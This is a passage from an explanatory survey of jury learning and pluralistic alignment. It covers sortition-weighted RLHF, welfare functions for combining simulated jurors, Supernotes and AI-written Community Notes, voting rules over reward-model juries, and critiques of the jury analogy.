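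Another option is to take the choice of people away from the developer. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did this with a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 people who had rated chatbot responses, using quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They designed the lottery so that the person least likely to be selected had as high a chance as the quotas allowed. They then trained language models on the panel's preferences alone and compared them with models trained on everyone's.

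A GPT-5.2 judge compared the models' answers against 75 principles drawn from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 US adults. For the largest, 8-billion-parameter model, it chose the version trained on the panel 61.8 percent of the time. When Sana and colleagues instead kept all the raters and weighted each by their chance of being selected for the panel, the judge chose the resulting version only 52.0 percent of the time. They prove that this weighting has the same training objective as the average over all possible panels, so representativeness alone cannot explain the panel's larger advantage. The draw may have been lucky, or repeated training on a tenth of the data may have helped. Only 56 of the 145 panelists were in the US part of the dataset, which makes it hard to treat the panel as a sample of the American public.

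A lottery limits the developer's power but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to choose the target population and the traits that set the quotas. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A community could set the quotas itself and leave the draw to chance. Gordon and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement, in which the owner of a news-sharing site invites members to test different juries and agree on one. A community's choice seems a better basis for authority than a developer's private one, but no study has yet tried this with jury learning.

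### Annotator privacy

Choosing a jury requires personal information about the annotators, some of it highly sensitive, such as sexual orientation. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover such details from the model or link them to other records. *When the Majority is Wrong* also notes that enough detail can identify an annotator. The risk is greatest for people with rare combinations of traits, who are often the people a user most wants on a jury. For example, only 54 annotators in the 2022 test set were Hispanic, male and conservative.

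Modeling more annotators may help protect their privacy. Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model of 5,002 people, far more than Davani and colleagues had modeled, but they say better privacy also depends on combining the individual predictions effectively, which they did not study. They add that developers sometimes don't need to know more about annotators. In jury learning, however, users need annotators' demographic traits to fill the seats.

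Gordon and colleagues propose telling annotators in advance that others may be able to recover their details. They also suggest differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect a model. Differential privacy conflicts with jury learning, which gets most of its accuracy from what it learns about each individual. Their proposal to open the interface to the public also conflicts with privacy, because the interface displays jurors' past annotations and recorded traits. A platform could publish the jury's composition and verdicts while hiding the individual jurors, but the public could not then check how well the model represents those jurors.

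## Simulated juries for language-model outputs

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning only on toxic comments, but they suggested medical decisions and design as next uses. A doctor comparing treatments might consult a jury that shares the patient's view of which sacrifices in quality of life are acceptable, and an amateur making a poster might want a jury that favors a particular school of art. The proposal to use juries to train or steer language models came only in later work, some of it co-written by Gordon.

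A toxicity juror rates one comment from 0 to 4, while a juror for a language model scores or ranks whole responses to a request. These responses can differ in accuracy, tone, length and politics at once. Each juror therefore needs their own reward model, and the preference data have to record who made each judgment.

These simulated people are different from an "LLM jury", which now usually means a panel of large language models that grade another model's outputs, as in Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*

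### Combining the jurors' scores

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which Gordon co-wrote, is a proposal for AI systems that serve people with different values. It defines a "jury-pluralistic" benchmark. For each juror *i*, a function *j*<sub>*i*</sub> scores how much that person values a response to a request. A welfare function then combines all the jurors' scores into one. A language model does well on the benchmark if its responses have high welfare scores, and developers can use existing methods to train a model to increase those scores.

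In jury learning, a user who wants to protect a minority gives it more seats. A welfare function offers another way to do this, because the user can keep the seats as they are and change how the scores combine. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of functions with one adjustable parameter, α, which sets how much inequality between jurors counts against a response:

*w*<sub>α</sub> = ((1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *j*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1−α</sup>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup> for α ≥ 0, α ≠ 1

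At α = 1 the function is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest score on the jury. Suppose three jurors give one response 9, 9 and 1, and another response 6, 6 and 5:

| Welfare function | α | Scores 9, 9, 1 | Scores 6, 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 6.33 | 5.67 |
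| Geometric mean | 1 | 4.33 | 5.65 |
| Worst-off juror | ∞ | 1 | 5 |

The first response wins on the average but loses on the other two. The order reverses at an α of about 0.4, so even a mild aversion to inequality changes the result in this case. Sorensen and colleagues suggest trying a range of values for α and do not recommend a single value.

They warn that estimating each juror's function precisely may take a lot of data. Grouping people by a trait such as nationality would take less, but the toxicity research found that traits predict individual judgments poorly. They also warn that people's scores may not be comparable, since one person's 9 may express no more enthusiasm than another's 6.

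The second problem is especially awkward for reward models trained on comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of one juror's scores doesn't change any prediction for that juror. Adding 6 to the third juror's scores in the example gives the responses scores of 9, 9, 7 and 6, 6, 11. The first response now also wins on the geometric mean and on the worst-off juror's score. The average still ranks the responses as before, though stretching one juror's scale could change that too. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off juror therefore has to put all the jurors' scores on a common scale first, which the comparisons alone don't provide.

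Sorensen and colleagues accept that training may require simulated jurors, but they want human annotators to check the results where possible. Researchers have run such checks on several systems, including one that writes fact-checking notes.

### Supernotes

On the social network X, volunteers in the Community Notes program write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that about nine in ten posts with a proposed note had none that met this standard. The paper introduces a system that merges the existing notes on a post into a new one that people with different views might accept.

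For each post, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes from different selections of the existing notes. Automatic filters removed candidates that were opinionated or too long, or that contained invalid or new links. The system then drew a jury at random from Community Notes raters and predicted whether each would rate a candidate "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". It based each prediction on the text of the post and the note, and on two numbers for the rater, one for general generosity and one for viewpoint. De and colleagues trained and tested the prediction model on 2.1 million public ratings, and it reached an AUC of 0.85 on ratings not used in training.

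De and colleagues drew each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. When the system instead assigned each juror their most likely rating, a juror with a 60 percent chance of choosing "helpful" did so every time, and the notes' overall scores came out too high. Drawing ratings at random cut the average error in those scores from 0.16 to 0.09.

To combine the ratings, they used Community Notes' own formula, which models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

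μ + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub> · *f*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here μ is a baseline, *i*<sub>*u*</sub> is the user's generosity, and the product of *f*<sub>*u*</sub> and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> measures how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*<sub>*n*</sub>, is the note's helpfulness score. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the product explains their ratings and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> stays low. A note therefore needs agreement across viewpoints to score well, so nobody has to reserve jury seats for each side. De and colleagues mention that a more polarized jury might suit sensitive political posts, but they did not try one.

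They then showed the winning candidates, called Supernotes, to 42 US participants, split evenly between left and right. Each participant compared a Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts from a pool of 100, without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time. This result applies only to posts where the simulated jury had scored the Supernote above the best existing note and above 0.4, the platform's threshold for display, because other posts were excluded from the pool.

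The participants' ratings also produced lower scores than the simulated jury had predicted. The Supernotes' average helpfulness score was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. One likely reason the scores fell short of the predictions is that choosing the highest of 100 predictions favors candidates whose scores the model has overestimated. Another is that each note had only about five ratings, and the Community Notes formula pulls the scores of such notes toward zero.

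A second experiment nearly isolated the jury's contribution. On 40 posts, twenty participants compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates by the same language model and preferred the Supernotes 61.5 percent of the time. The filters may account for a little of this preference, but they rejected few candidates. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the two results together imply that a random candidate would beat the best existing note about 65 percent of the time. On that rough estimate, merging the notes helped somewhat more than the jury did, although nobody tested this directly.

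Supernotes resembles jury learning but draws mostly on other work. De and colleagues say it builds on a 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues that writes consensus statements for groups with different opinions, and on work by Fish and colleagues (2023) that combines language models with voting theory. The Supernotes paper cites jury learning once, in an appendix, as an example of averaging jurors' scores.

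### What Community Notes did next

X has since let language models write Community Notes alongside people, but only people rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which De co-wrote, proposed this arrangement, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. By June 2026, a single AI writer built by the Community Notes team was producing 52 percent of the notes that raters found helpful enough to display (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026).

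That writer also uses predicted judgments. It drafts several notes, estimates how likely each is to succeed with raters, and discards the weak ones to save volunteers' time. Its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings. But its models predict the community's overall decision, not individual raters' votes, and real raters still decide the outcome. Miller and colleagues mention Supernotes only as a system tested offline with recruited participants.

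A live experiment suggests why predicting individual ratings would not be enough on such a platform. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and this advantage shrank toward both political extremes. Yet 13.07 percent of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes.

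That comparison is unfair to the AI writer, because X let it see posts only after enough users had flagged them. Its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18. A simulated jury could predict every rating correctly and still be wrong about which notes X will display, because that also depends on how many people see a note in time.

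### Jurors who vote

Voting doesn't require simulated jurors to share a common scale. If each juror only ranks the candidate responses, adding a constant to one juror's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the result. But votes don't record how strongly jurors feel. If three jurors score one response 9, 9, 1 and another 6, 6, 5, a majority vote picks the first by two to one, however much the third juror dislikes it.

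Freedman (2026) proposes a system of this kind in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. A language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Freedman does not cite jury learning but does cite Sorensen and colleagues, who build on it.

To keep the jurors cheap, Freedman uses low-rank reward models. A developer first learns a small number *K* of shared reward functions, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>*K*</sub>, from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward model is then a weighted mix of them:

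*R*<sub>*n*</sub> = *w*<sub>*n*1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*nK*</sub>*v*<sub>*K*</sub>

Adding a new person requires estimating only their *K* weights, which takes little data. Freedman reports that Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) needed as few as ten comparisons per person. If this holds up on contested questions, it would resolve much of Sorensen and colleagues' concern about data, and a community could add its own members to a jury in minutes. But if the shared functions don't capture something that matters to a new juror, more comparisons from that person won't fix it. This is again most likely to affect people who resemble few others in the original data.

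Freedman's demonstration does not test this, because all its jurors were simulated. Freedman set the shared functions by hand, one for each of six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire, such as care, loyalty and purity. The jurors represented people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and their weights on these functions followed Freedman's assumptions about each period. The fitted reward models ranked 86 to 91 percent of response pairs in the same order as the jurors' true preferences. Real people would probably be harder to fit, since their preferences are not exact mixtures of six known functions.

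The demonstration is more informative about voting rules. Juries of 30 chose among ten answers to each of three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman compared four rules:

- Plurality counts only first choices.
- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the weakest answer and transfers its votes.
- Borda gives points for every position in a ranking.
- Copeland picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

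Freedman drew each jury 200 times. When the juries had equal numbers of jurors from each century, the most frequent winner depended on the voting rule for two of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century jurors' favorite more often than any other answer, though on marriage it won less than half of the draws. Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century jurors' favorite in at least about two thirds of the draws. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another far more than jurors from the other centuries did, which probably concentrated their first choices on one answer. Borda and Copeland use the full rankings, so an answer that many people find tolerable can beat the favorite of a united minority. On witchcraft, all four rules usually chose the same answer.

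A developer could therefore publish a jury's exact composition and still decide the outcome by choosing the voting rule. Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, and under some rules near-duplicates split the vote of the people who like them.

Freedman also addresses jurors going out of date, a problem for any jury drawn from an old dataset. Freedman proposes recruiting new people in regular rounds and keeping only those from the last ω rounds. If the population's values shift by at most δ per round, outdated jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. With a window of five rounds, that limit is 2δ. A shorter window lowers the limit but leaves fewer jurors, so chance has more influence on who is represented. Errors in fitting each juror's weights also add to the distance.

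Simulated juries need to be checked against real people in each group, even when their overall results look accurate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose a certain option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts the overall figure of 50 percent. A mixed jury built on that model could look accurate, but a jury drawn from either group alone would usually vote the wrong way.

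### The limits of the courtroom comparison

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) call Sorensen and colleagues' term "jury pluralism" poorly chosen. Courts tell jurors to set their own preferences aside and decide what the law allows them to conclude, and ideally any competent jury would reach the same verdict. A jury-pluralistic benchmark pools preferences, so different jurors should produce different results. The criticism applies equally to the 2022 method, since choosing a jury would be pointless if every jury agreed. Leibo and colleagues think the courtroom comparison better suits paid raters who apply a company's written instructions regardless of their own views.

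Gordon and colleagues had drawn a more limited comparison with juries. They wrote that they borrowed only two features of US juries: a group of voters instead of a single decision maker, and some process for selecting its members. They left out deliberation, and they noted that opposing sides in court argue over who serves, whereas in jury learning one user decides.

The lack of deliberation matters more for language-model responses than for toxicity ratings. Suppose a chatbot's medical answer contains a dangerous dose and only one of twelve jurors, a nurse, would notice. She could explain the error in a jury room and change the other eleven votes, but in a simulated jury her objection is only one low score among twelve, so the answer may well win under an average or a majority vote.

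Leibo and colleagues also disagree more deeply with this line of research. They argue that societies hold together because people accept certain ways of settling disputes as legitimate, even when they lose, and that this may matter more than how well a system combines preferences. They would prefer many communities adapting AI models to their own norms over a single model built to represent everybody. That would make some conflicts between communities less pressing, but members of a single forum also disagree, as the wheelchair example shows, so the forum would still have to decide whose judgments its model follows.
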